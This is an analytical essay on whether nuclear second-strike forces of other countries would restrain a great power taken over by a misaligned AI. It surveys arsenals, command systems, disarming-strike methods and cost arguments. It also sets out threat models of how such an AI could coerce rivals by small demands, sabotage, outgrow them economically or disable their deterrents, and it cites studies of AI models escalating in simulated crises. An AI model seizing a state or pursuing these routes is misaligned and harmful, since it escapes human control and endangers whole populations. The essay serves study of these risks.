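# Other states' nuclear second-strike forces as a check on an AI-controlled great power

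## Second-strike forces and the scenario of an AI-run great power

A second-strike force is the part of a country's nuclear arsenal that can survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate. The large nuclear powers have relied on such forces since the Cold War to deter one another from attacking. Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs the expected gain. A government that expects retaliation to destroy its own cities has good reason not to strike first, even if the strike would go well. Humans govern all nine countries that now have nuclear weapons.

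Suppose a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and the public did not intend and would reject, comes to direct the government and armed forces of the United States, China or Russia. In this AI-run state, the AI controls the nuclear weapons, and the human population still lives there. The other eight nuclear-armed countries, the outside states, remain under human control and keep their arsenals. Would those arsenals restrain the AI-run state?

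Optimists expect other states' second-strike forces to restrain an AI-run great power for the same reasons that they have restrained human governments. Sceptics reply that an AI with a large enough technical lead could disarm its rivals, or that the threat of retaliation may not deter a misaligned AI, because retaliation kills people and the AI may not care about people.

### Attack, coercion and containment

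Nuclear weapons are much better at holding back an AI-run state from some actions than from others. They are best at deterring an attack on their owner. A country facing invasion or nuclear bombardment has little left to lose by retaliating, so its threat to retaliate is easy to believe.

Coercion is harder to rule out. It means extracting concessions by threats, from trade pressure up to an ultimatum. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that nuclear weapons limit how far coercion can go. Pressing a nuclear-armed rival on its territory or the survival of its regime creates a real risk of nuclear escalation. Winter-Levy gives the example of the United States and Russia. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, yet there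 are firm limits to what the United States can make Russia do. A great power would still have plenty of room to apply pressure that doesn't threaten a rival's territory or regime.

Containment, which means keeping the AI-run state within its present borders and influence without removing the AI, is the hardest goal for second-strike forces to achieve. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States and a nuclear threat over it would not have been credible. They expect nuclear weapons to be similarly ineffective at containing a power with a commanding lead in AI, which could win proxy wars and push its rivals out of distant regions while leaving their home territory alone.

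These writers discuss a human government with better AI than its rivals, but the limits they describe also apply to an AI-run great power. Those limits depend on what a government can credibly threaten, and in this scenario humans still run the governments making the threats. A president would probably not risk losing a capital city to defend a stretch of another country's waters. Even perfect containment would leave the AI in control of a great power's laboratories and factories, with time to use them.

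### How a second-strike force works

Retaliation begins with detecting an attack. Satellites with infrared sensors pick up the heat of a missile's exhaust, and large ground radars then track the missile. Russia and the United States require two independent kinds of detection before they authorise a launch, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). China is building a similar system. The US Defense Department has assessed that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Such a missile flies for roughly half an hour, so a government with good sensors has a little time to fire before the incoming warheads land, which is called launch on warning. A government that prefers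 to wait needs weapons that will survive the attack.

Someone then has to order a launch, and the order has to reach the crews. Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, networks and procedures that detect an attack and carry the order to fire. In the United States, the president alone can order a launch. In Russia, three men are believed to have the briefcases that can authorise one: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. According to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the president's order needs a second signature from one of the other two. China's Central Military Commission keeps control of most warheads in peacetime and would release them to the missile brigades in a crisis. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages of alert between normal peacetime operations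 and a launch.

The weapons also have to survive until the launch order comes. A silo is a hardened underground tube that holds one missile, and silo-based forces rely on this hardening and on the number of silos to survive. Enemies can locate silos, however. Researchers have used commercial satellite images to map China's three new silo fields, where the silos are about three kilometres apart. One attacking missile with several separately aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. Russia and the United States have therefore for decades kept their silo missiles ready to launch before an attack arrives.

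A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a long-range missile. It survives by moving and by hiding in tunnels or under bridges and netting. Russia and China have mobile launchers, but the United States does not. Winter-Levy says this is because Americans would not put up with nuclear missiles on the highway. Crews can also fire before they are hit. In a Chinese exercise in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Standard procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the crews to launch on the spot.

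A missile submarine (SSBN) is nuclear-powered and carries long-range nuclear missiles. It can stay underwater for months, and strategists generally consider it the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy, as long as nobody learns to track it. It is vulnerable in harbour, as bombers are on the ground. Bombers survive by taking off or dispersing before an attack arrives. Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, and arming them would take hours or days.

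Last of all, the surviving missiles and aircraft must get past whatever defences the attacker has.

### Targets and "unacceptable damage"

Nuclear planners distinguish counterforce attacks, which hit an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems, from countervalue attacks, which hit cities, people and industry. A country that strikes first will usually want to hit counterforce targets to limit retaliation. By the time its enemy strikes back, the attacker's silos may be empty, so second-strike threats have traditionally relied on countervalue attacks.

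The countervalue damage needed for deterrence is usually described as "unacceptable", which leaves open who must find it unacceptable. Robert McNamara, US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, tried to quantify it. By the end of his term, the test was that American forces, after absorbing a Soviet first strike, could still kill between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Earlier versions had set higher figures. McNamara's analysts had looked for the point at which extra warheads stopped adding much damage. They found that about 400 one-megaton warheads would be enough, and that doubling the number would add much less damage because the first 400 would already have hit the largest cities.

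The criterion was partly a budgeting device that the Pentagon used to decide when to stop buying weapons. Nobody had shown that the loss of a tenth of their people would fail to deter Soviet leaders. Estimates of what is enough still vary widely. In November 2026, President Trump said of nuclear weapons, "You only need about ten" (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). All of these numbers are guesses about what would deter human leaders, and they are based on losses that human leaders care about.

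### The nine arsenals

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and waiting to be dismantled. "Deployed" in the table below means fitted to missiles or held at bases with operational forces. The other stockpiled warheads are in storage and would need some preparation before use.

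| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Main means of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 intercontinental missiles (silo and mobile), 13 missile submarines, 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 silo missiles, 14 missile submarines, 65 nuclear-capable bombers |
| China | 620 | about 34 | 475 intercontinental and 300 intermediate-range launchers, 6 missile submarines, 20 bombers |
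| France | 290 | 280 | 4 missile submarines, 50 aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 missile submarines |
| India | 190 | about 12 | 88 land-based launchers, 48 aircraft, a few missile submarines |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 126 land-based launchers, 36 aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 50 land-based missiles, aircraft, possibly submarine-launched cruise missiles |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | land-based missiles of all ranges |

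The first column gives the figures that newspapers print, but they can be a misleading measure of second-strike capability. China has 620 warheads, but on an ordinary day it may have only about 34 on its launchers, with the rest stored in regional depots and a central hardened facility in the Qinling mountains. In their study of China's forces, Kristensen and colleagues do not think this matters greatly, since a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of rising tension in which China could fit warheads to missiles. That is a reasonable view of human adversaries, but it depends on the attacker's preparations being visible or on a quarrel building up in public, and an AI-run state might attack without either.

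The Chinese figures are also uncertain. The US Defense Department says that China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the new silos, but Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no sign of widespread loading. They can match the American estimate of China's warheads only by assigning many of them to those silos.

High alert is even less common, with between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide ready on ballistic missiles for launch at short notice. Nearly all of them are Russian or American.

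The smaller powers' submarine fleets are small as well. Britain has four missile submarines and always keeps at least one at sea, carrying about 40 warheads. France also has four and has long kept at least one on patrol. One is in overhaul at any time, and each of the other three has about 80 warheads assigned to it. China has six, and the Pentagon describes their patrols as "near-continuous", which allows for gaps. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed four of them at their base on Hainan Island and the other two at a shipyard, so none was at sea. On a given day, an attacker would have to find only one or two submarines at sea for each of these countries, and sometimes none for China.

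No treaty now limits any of these forces. New START, the last agreement to cap American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year, and although the United States declined, Russia says it is still observing them. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Russia could in theory increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers, though reloading could take months for the submarines and years for the land-based missiles.

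On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set no limits or steps towards them. The Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "woefully insufficient" and notes that no arms-control negotiations are under way with either Russia or China. An AI that took over one of the three countries would be free to build more nuclear weapons. Its neighbours would be too, but they would also have lost the data exchange through which Washington and Moscow used to learn roughly what weapons the other had.

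### Who is left in each case

Which arsenals remain as a check depends on which country the AI controls. Subtracting each candidate from the SIPRI totals gives a first comparison.

| AI-run state | Warheads the AI inherits | Outside stockpiles | Outside deployed warheads | Largest outside holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 6,045 | 2,242 | Russia |
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,345 | 2,216 | United States |
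| China | 620 | 9,125 | 3,978 | Russia and the United States |

**If the AI-run state is the United States**, Russia provides most of the check. It would hold about 80 per cent of the deployed warheads outside American control and almost all of those on high alert. China, the next most important check, may have over 300 intercontinental missiles, which could deliver more than 400 warheads once loaded. Its submarines would add little, because their missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea and can reach only its north-western part from waters further north. India's, Pakistan's and Israel's land-based missiles cannot reach the United States. North Korea has intercontinental missiles, but there is no public evidence that it has a working warhead for them.

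Britain is the difficult case in this group because its deterrent depends on the United States. Its only nuclear weapons are on submarines, which carry American-designed Trident missiles. Britain has bought the right to 58 of these missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy. If an AI took over the United States, a British submarine already on patrol would still have its missiles. But Britain would then depend on an AI-run state to maintain and replace its whole deterrent, and the AI would have the complete technical records of the missile Britain was threatening it with. These problems may not matter in a crisis lasting days, but they probably would over years.

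America's allies would lose its protection at the same moment. The 100 to 120 American bombs thought to be at air bases in Europe are in the custody of the US Air Force, so they should be counted among the AI's weapons. That would leave Europe with the 515 British and French warheads. Britain and France agreed in the Northwood Declaration of July 2025 that they can coordinate their forces against extreme threats to Europe.

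**If the state is Russia**, the United States provides most of the check, again with about 80 per cent of the deployed warheads held by other states. British and French forces would face the adversary they were built to deter, with their main ally intact. But the AI would have the world's largest stockpile, including nearly 1,800 shorter-range weapons, and the other side has few weapons of that kind.

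**If the state is China**, the outside states look strongest. They include the United States and Russia, which have the two largest arsenals, while the AI starts with 620 warheads. However capable it is, it could not multiply them quickly. China's existing plutonium and enriched uranium might be enough for about 1,000 warheads by 2030, and going far beyond that would require producing more fissile material.

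Goldstein and Salib describe the race to build the most capable AI as one between the United States and China, which makes Russia the least likely of the three to produce such an AI. The case of an AI-run United States then deserves the most attention. It is uncomfortable because most of the world's remaining deterrent power would be in Moscow, where the government might or might not see defending other countries as its business. The totals in the table also combine the arsenals of states that may not act together. India and Pakistan fought each other in May 2025, and Britain and France keep their arsenals chiefly to deter Russia. Each outside state's weapons protect that state first, and most countries have no nuclear weapons.

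### Three ways to remove a second strike

Writing for 80,000 Hours, Lalwani sets out three ways an attacker can avoid retaliation. It can destroy the weapons before launch, which means locating every submarine and mobile launcher as well as the silos. It can block the order to fire by disabling the command and control networks that carry it. Or it can intercept the missiles in flight.

A disarming first strike is an attack that destroys or disables so much of an arsenal that no unacceptable retaliation follows. Anything less is damage limitation: the attacker suffers a smaller blow than it would have done, but still suffers one. Since the three methods work on successive stages, an attacker can combine them, and none has to be perfect. If a country has *W* warheads ready, and the attacker destroys a share *d*, cuts off a share *b* of the remainder from their orders, and shoots down a share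 *i* of those that fly, the number that arrive is

*W* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *i*).

Russia has about 1,596 warheads deployed on ballistic missiles. With illustrative successive losses of 90, 50 and 50 per cent, about 40 would get through, which is as many as one British submarine carries. Real outcomes would vary in larger steps, because all the warheads on a submarine survive or are lost together. Russia has about 704 warheads on the eleven submarines that are not in refit, or 64 on each, so an attacker that missed one at sea would have 64 more warheads to account for.

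## The case that intact arsenals would restrain an AI-run state

*Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a reprint of a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, makes the fullest case that a large lead in AI would not let one great power dominate the others. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that the winner of the AI race would still have to respect any rival able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. They developed the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Both pieces are about human governments, so some of their reasons may not apply to an AI-run state.

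### Resolve and power

When two countries can each destroy the other's cities after absorbing an attack, neither can win a war between them, however rich or well armed it is. Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, two American theorists of nuclear strategy, held that disputes between such countries depend on resolve, meaning how much risk of nuclear war a government will run before it gives way. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy calls this the "balance of nerves". Governments can pressure each other by putting forces on alert or moving troops into disputed territory, because each step raises the chance that an accident or a misjudgement will start a war nobody chose. They rarely need to threaten a deliberate nuclear attack, and such a threat would be hard to believe.

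A simple model shows why the side with more at stake has the advantage. Measure everything against the result of backing down. A government gains *V* if its opponent backs down instead, and loses *L* if the crisis ends in nuclear war. If the chance of war is *p*, standing firm pays as long as (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pL*, or

*p* < *V* / (*V* + *L*).

Suppose nuclear war would do 100 units of harm to either side. A great power that wants a concession worth 1 unit should accept up to about a 1 per cent risk of war. If the same concession would be a loss of 25 units to its opponent, because it means giving up territory or the regime itself, the opponent should accept up to 20 per cent. The numbers are invented, and real leaders don't make this calculation, but the model shows what a lead in AI would have to change. The size of the economy is not a factor in the model, and better weapons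 help the great power only if they reduce the damage it would suffer itself.

Winter-Levy illustrates the resulting limit on coercion with the United States and Russia. In a more lopsided example from the interview, the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they have little ability to influence it on issues it cares about. Winter-Levy adds that sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns have a very mixed record against nuclear-armed states.

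The Russian comparison is the better evidence, because nobody doubts that Russia could retaliate. North Korea resisted American pressure for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006, with China as a neighbour and protector and artillery in range of Seoul, so it is hard to say how much of its freedom comes from nuclear weapons.

There is some evidence that resolve also matters more than strength when AI systems make the decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In games without a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost every contest with the other models despite having the larger nuclear force, by 57 per cent to 43. The other models had come to expect that it would not use its nuclear weapons. Under a deadline, it became willing to use them and won three-quarters of its games. However, each game had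 a winner and a loser, and the models faced no real consequences.

### An attack that cannot be rehearsed

Nuclear arsenals would restrain an AI-run state only as long as retaliation is secure. To escape that restraint, the state would have to disarm its rival, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani think is much harder than most writers on AI assume. It would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and silos at nearly the same moment, because any it left for later could fire, and a single surviving submarine could make victory meaningless.

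An attacker that is very likely to destroy any single target can still be unlikely to destroy them all. If all eleven Russian submarines not in refit were at sea, and an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it would destroy all of them about nine times in ten. Adding a hundred mobile launchers at the same odds would lower the chance of destroying everything to about one in three. These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but one good decoy might fool the sensors everywhere, and the attacker would find out only afterwards.

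Nobody can practise a disarming strike on the real targets. Planting and testing malware in a rival's nuclear command network could look like the start of an attack, and a replica of the network is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system. Lalwani points out that a country can't be certain it has found every weapon unless it is also certain it has seen through every countermeasure. The defender only needs to keep the attacker unsure, which doesn't require matching its technology. Many countermeasures are cheap, such as netting over roads, dummy launchers and launchers that drive faster. Edward Geist of RAND, an American research organisation, has argued that AI could also help the hiding side by improving its deceptions.

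Academic strategists and American governments disagree about how sure an attacker needs to be of destroying an arsenal. Most academic strategists think that anything short of near-perfection is useless. The interview summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) gives the example of 5 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal surviving, which would still do vast damage to the United States. For Russia, 5 per cent of the deployed warheads is about 90. American governments have long planned for damage limitation, because they consider losing two cities very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy regards this as a political question that no technical advance can settle. How sure an attacker needs to be therefore depends partly on how much loss its leaders would accept.

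### The American monopoly of 1945–49

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that a country able to disarm its rivals would do it. Their main historical example is the United States, which did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. On Winter-Levy's reading, American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a preventive nuclear attack, and they did not want another war or the reputation of an aggressor.

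This is true, but American leaders had less force to hold back than the word "monopoly" suggests. They had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in reply to an attack. Early American nuclear policy also concentrated on locking in the lead, partly by greatly enlarging the stockpile, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The monopoly brought little control over Soviet behaviour. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb of its own.

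The example has a more basic weakness as evidence about an AI-run state, because the Soviet Union had no second-strike force in 1948. Since fear of nuclear retaliation could not have restrained the United States, the episode is evidence about the scruples and politics of a particular human government. The same problem affects the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, which Winter-Levy cites to show that technological dominance does not always bring political control. Neither the North Vietnamese nor the Taliban had nuclear weapons. The United States gave up because, after years of war, its voters and leaders were no longer willing to bear the losses and expense, and an AI might keep fighting for longer.

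### How far the restraint reaches

Goldstein and Salib argue more cautiously that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI. If it does not, the world becomes much more dangerous whoever wins. They lean towards thinking arsenals would be hard to disable, partly because the technology is so old. The first nuclear weapons contained no computers, and missiles can work with 1950s electronics. Goldstein and Salib see hacking the systems that transmit launch orders as a more serious possibility.

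They also expect threatened governments to take drastic measures. A government might give more people the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone regularly cancels the launch. A weak state could hide a large stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, causing a nuclear winter. Missile defences would be useless against that threat because there would be no missile to intercept. These measures would all make an accidental nuclear war more likely. The threat of nuclear winter would also deter only an attacker that needs a habitable climate.

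Even if the arsenals stay intact, they would do little to contain the leading power outside its rivals' borders. Goldstein and Salib think there might then be many more proxy wars without a much greater risk of nuclear war, as long as the leading power did not invade nuclear-armed states. An AI-run state could take over a large part of the world this way.

An AI-run state might also pressure the nuclear-armed states themselves gradually. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how a country with a large lead could make a series of demands, each too small to fight over. In its example, the United States wants independence for Taiwan. It builds up overwhelming conventional forces and uses propaganda to persuade the Chinese elite that a war over the island would end in humiliation. Untraceable automated sabotage also slows China's industry and military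 research, so China is weaker each time a new demand arrives.

In the model above, this tactic divides a demand worth 25 units to the defender into 25 demands worth 1 unit each. The defender would run a 20 per cent risk of nuclear war to refuse the whole demand, but only about a 1 per cent risk to refuse any one part. It can defeat the tactic only by treating an early demand as if everything depended on it, and by convincing its opponent that it will.

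A country could also dominate its rivals without demanding anything. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers what happens if AI and robots can do all work. Output could then go into making more workers, so that a larger economy would also grow faster. Forethought models this with the equation

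*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, in proportion to the size of the economy. If one country starts twice as large as another, its output heads towards infinity at the point when the smaller country has only doubled. No real economy could follow the curve to its end, and most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much, but the curve shows how a modest lead could become an enormous one.

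Trade and copying make it harder for one state to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Forethought thinks a leader would need to start with more than half of world output, accept losses while it cut its trade, and have enough internal discipline to stop its technology from spreading. A normal American government would find this very hard because American companies would compete to sell that technology abroad. An AI that directed the whole state might not, and Forethought makes a similar point about a small group that seized power with the help of obedient AI systems.

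Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that Russia is especially vulnerable to being outgrown because it has almost no AI industry. Nuclear weapons would be its only remaining source of influence, and it might eventually collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did. According to the essay, China's chances are much better because it has its own AI industry.

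The main reply to this is that nobody can know in advance which step will lead to nuclear war, as *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concedes. A leader may put up with a great deal and then react violently to a minor provocation because of domestic politics or personal pride. To make small demands safely, an AI would have to predict or manipulate the decisions of particular people under stress, who might have their own AI advisers. Other states might also act before the AI-run state outgrew them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure other countries about its AI programme, warns that rivals might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid losing their sovereignty.

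This reply is persuasive for open demands on a nuclear state's territory. It is less persuasive for sabotage and economic growth, because neither gives the victim an obvious moment to respond. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that a smaller nuclear power trying to stop a superpower's AI programme could draw only vague red lines and enforce them only through a final, all-out act, which makes its threats hard to believe.

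Governments also sometimes ignore their own red lines. Russia had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts how Ukraine destroyed Russian strategic bombers with cheap drones in June 2025 and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The episode shows that an attacker can damage a nuclear arsenal without suffering nuclear retaliation. It does not show what would happen if someone began sinking Russia's submarines, because the bombers were the least important part of its nuclear forces. An AI-run state could learn from many such cases, but it would still have to guess how a government would respond to the next attack.

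### Which reasons carry over to an AI

Some of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's arguments apply whether a human or an AI governs the attacking country. Seawater blocks radar, and missiles take about half an hour to cross between continents. Other states can also hang nets and build decoys, but a more capable attacker would see through more of these countermeasures, so the case for relying on them weakens as the AI's lead grows.

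Like a human government, an AI could not fully rehearse a disarming strike. It could practise parts of the attack by following foreign submarines for months, testing its sensors on its own fleet and running millions of simulated strikes. But it could not practise hitting every target at once, or observe how the other side's officers behave when their systems go down. Its simulations would also depend on secret information that it might have wrong.

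Public opinion is a less dependable restraint. A misaligned AI doesn't stand for election, and it may not care about being seen as the aggressor. But if it governs in secret through human officials, it still needs a president willing to order an attack and crews willing to carry it out, and their scruples remain an obstacle. That obstacle would shrink as the AI replaced people with machines.

The nuclear taboo is the widespread belief that no decent government would use nuclear weapons first. In Payne's simulated crises, the taboo did not stop AI models from crossing from conventional to nuclear weapons, though they treated that step as an important threshold. Models might be expected to absorb the taboo because they learn from human writing.

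Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found more restraint. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, varying which country had to decide, and asked them to choose among five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers were a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers. The format may explain much of the difference, since Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent over many turns, while these models gave advice on a single decision.

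The restraint that Jensen and colleagues found was not very stable. When they gave a model the same prompt five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of prompts. Newer models have since replaced all the models in both studies, and neither study tested an AI that had rejected the values its makers tried to give it. Such an AI might fully understand the taboo but see it only as a fact about its opponents.

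Slow bureaucracies restrain human governments, which have to test new technology, train people to use it and change doctrine before relying on it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities, and describes "trust gaps", periods when a technology works better than its users believe. An AI in command would not underestimate itself in this way. It would still have to build and position the sensors and weapons, so only the delay caused by human mistrust would disappear.

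Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. Any sensible president would wonder whether the system was right, and would hesitate to launch hundreds of warheads based on its claim. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war looks like, whereas the consequences of losing an AI race are vague, so they are likely to prefer the risk of losing the race. In an AI-run state, the system that found the weapons might also decide whether to attack, without having to persuade anyone.

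The AI would still have its own doubts. If it is as capable as this scenario assumes, it should know that an untested plan can fail, and it may judge the odds better than an overconfident general would. Whether those doubts would restrain it depends on what it stands to lose. A human leader who sees a one-in-ten chance of missing a submarine thinks of the cities the submarine could destroy. If the AI valued those cities at 1 unit instead of 100, it would accept up to an even chance of nuclear war for a concession worth 1, according to the model above.

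## The case that a large AI lead would disarm other nuclear states

An attacker that could destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons would not have to win a nuclear standoff with them. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the most detailed case that a lead in AI could make such an attack possible. It appears in a short article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), and a much longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Both build on an older debate about whether better missiles and sensors were already making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy.

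### Accuracy and sensing

In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States was close to being able to disarm both Russia and China with a nuclear first strike. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction. American forces had steadily improved, while Russia's had decayed and China's had modernised very slowly. Lieber and Press expected the balance to keep moving in America's favour.

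That forecast has held up poorly. Pimpale notes that Russia has since restored its warning radar network and that China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025.

Their technical argument has held up better. In a policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have made hardening less effective. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017 the figure was about 90 per cent. If each shot succeeds or fails independently, an attacker would have needed 49 of the older warheads to be 99 per cent sure of destroying one silo, but would need only two of the newer ones. Firing two at each of 200 silos would leave about two silos intact on average, though their owner might have launched the missiles inside before the warheads arrived.

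Concealment has weakened more slowly. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have since made such searches easier. They also point out that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. They still think the strongest countries should be able to protect their arsenals, but that weaker ones will struggle.

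In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for applying their thesis to American missile submarines. The objection matters most if the AI-run state is Russia or China, because American submarines would then provide much of the restraint on it.

### Aschenbrenner's claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a country with a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, could destroy a rival's nuclear forces without suffering significant casualties. In his account, a billion automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers,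 mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the Gulf War, in which the coalition had a technical lead of 20 to 30 years. It lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. The war is a poor guide to a disarming strike, because the coalition could miss some of its targets and still win. The part most like a disarming strike, the hunt for mobile missiles, went badly. Aschenbrenner also cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defences stopped "99%" of about 300 missiles. At that rate, about 16 of the 1,596 warheads on Russia's ballistic missiles would get through.

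Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down. This makes the argument hard to test, because a century of unknown inventions might include almost anything. OpenAI uses a similar thought experiment in a paper on international security, supposing that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. That assumption is meant to help planners think and is not evidence that the speed-up will happen.

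Pimpale's version is easier to check because it relies on technologies engineers already understand and does not need superintelligence. It assumes that by the mid-2030s AI systems can do most of the desk work in designing and producing weapons. The software part of this forecast may come true early, since AI agents already often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

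### Six requirements for a disarming strike

Pimpale lists six things that an attacker must do in the same operation:

1. Prevent the victim from launching on warning, by using weapons that arrive very quickly or by disrupting the warning system.
2. Find and destroy the missile submarines at sea.
3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers.
4. Destroy all the silos, which usually takes an almost direct hit.
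5. Shoot down the missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo.

Pimpale's central claim is that meeting these requirements has been physically possible but too expensive. Governments have known for decades how to build radar satellites and interceptors, but they have not been able to afford enough of them.

The claim fits missile defence and the search for mobile launchers best. It fits submarines less well, because there is a dispute about what any sensor can detect through deep water. Money has little to do with the nuclear taboo, which Pimpale addresses through accuracy. He argues that a missile that lands within 10 to 15 metres of a silo could destroy it with a 0.3-kiloton warhead, which might keep deaths in the tens of thousands. A misaligned AI might not care about the number of deaths, but a strike that killed fewer people would be easier to justify to any human officers it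 still needed.

The supply of warheads is another constraint. Lieber and Press's 2006 attack plan, as Pimpale summarises it, used 2,890 warheads against 799 targets in Russia, because hardened targets needed several each. That is far more warheads than the United States now has deployed, and more than four times China's whole stockpile. Better accuracy would reduce the number needed, but an AI-run China would probably have to greatly enlarge its arsenal first, or destroy many of the targets without nuclear weapons.

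Pimpale mostly leaves out the smaller nuclear powers to save space, but an AI-run state could not ignore them. If it disarmed only Russia, the others would know what it could do and would have strong reason to disperse their own weapons.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other side's spending on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a country can build another nuclear missile for $1 million, and its enemy needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. Missile defence is then a losing strategy, because the enemy must spend $10 for every $1 spent on missiles. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the country with the missiles would have to spend $10 for every $1 spent on interceptors.

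This example assumes a hundredfold fall in the interceptor's price. Pimpale forecasts only that AI could cut military costs about tenfold, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. The example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. If a missile carries four warheads and each warhead takes four interceptors to stop, the defence costs $1.6 million per missile even at $100,000 per interceptor.

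A rich state can accept an unfavourable cost ratio because it can outspend a poor one. An AI-run state with an economy 20 times the size of Russia's could afford to spend $10 for every $1 Russia spent.

### Would AI make weapons cheaper?

Pimpale's best evidence comes from the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Most of this pays for desk work that AI might take over. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes to producing and launching rockets, which includes some engineering but also welding, assembly and materials.

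Given these shares, if AI made research and administration free but left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. A tenfold fall would also require production to become two-thirds to four-fifths cheaper.

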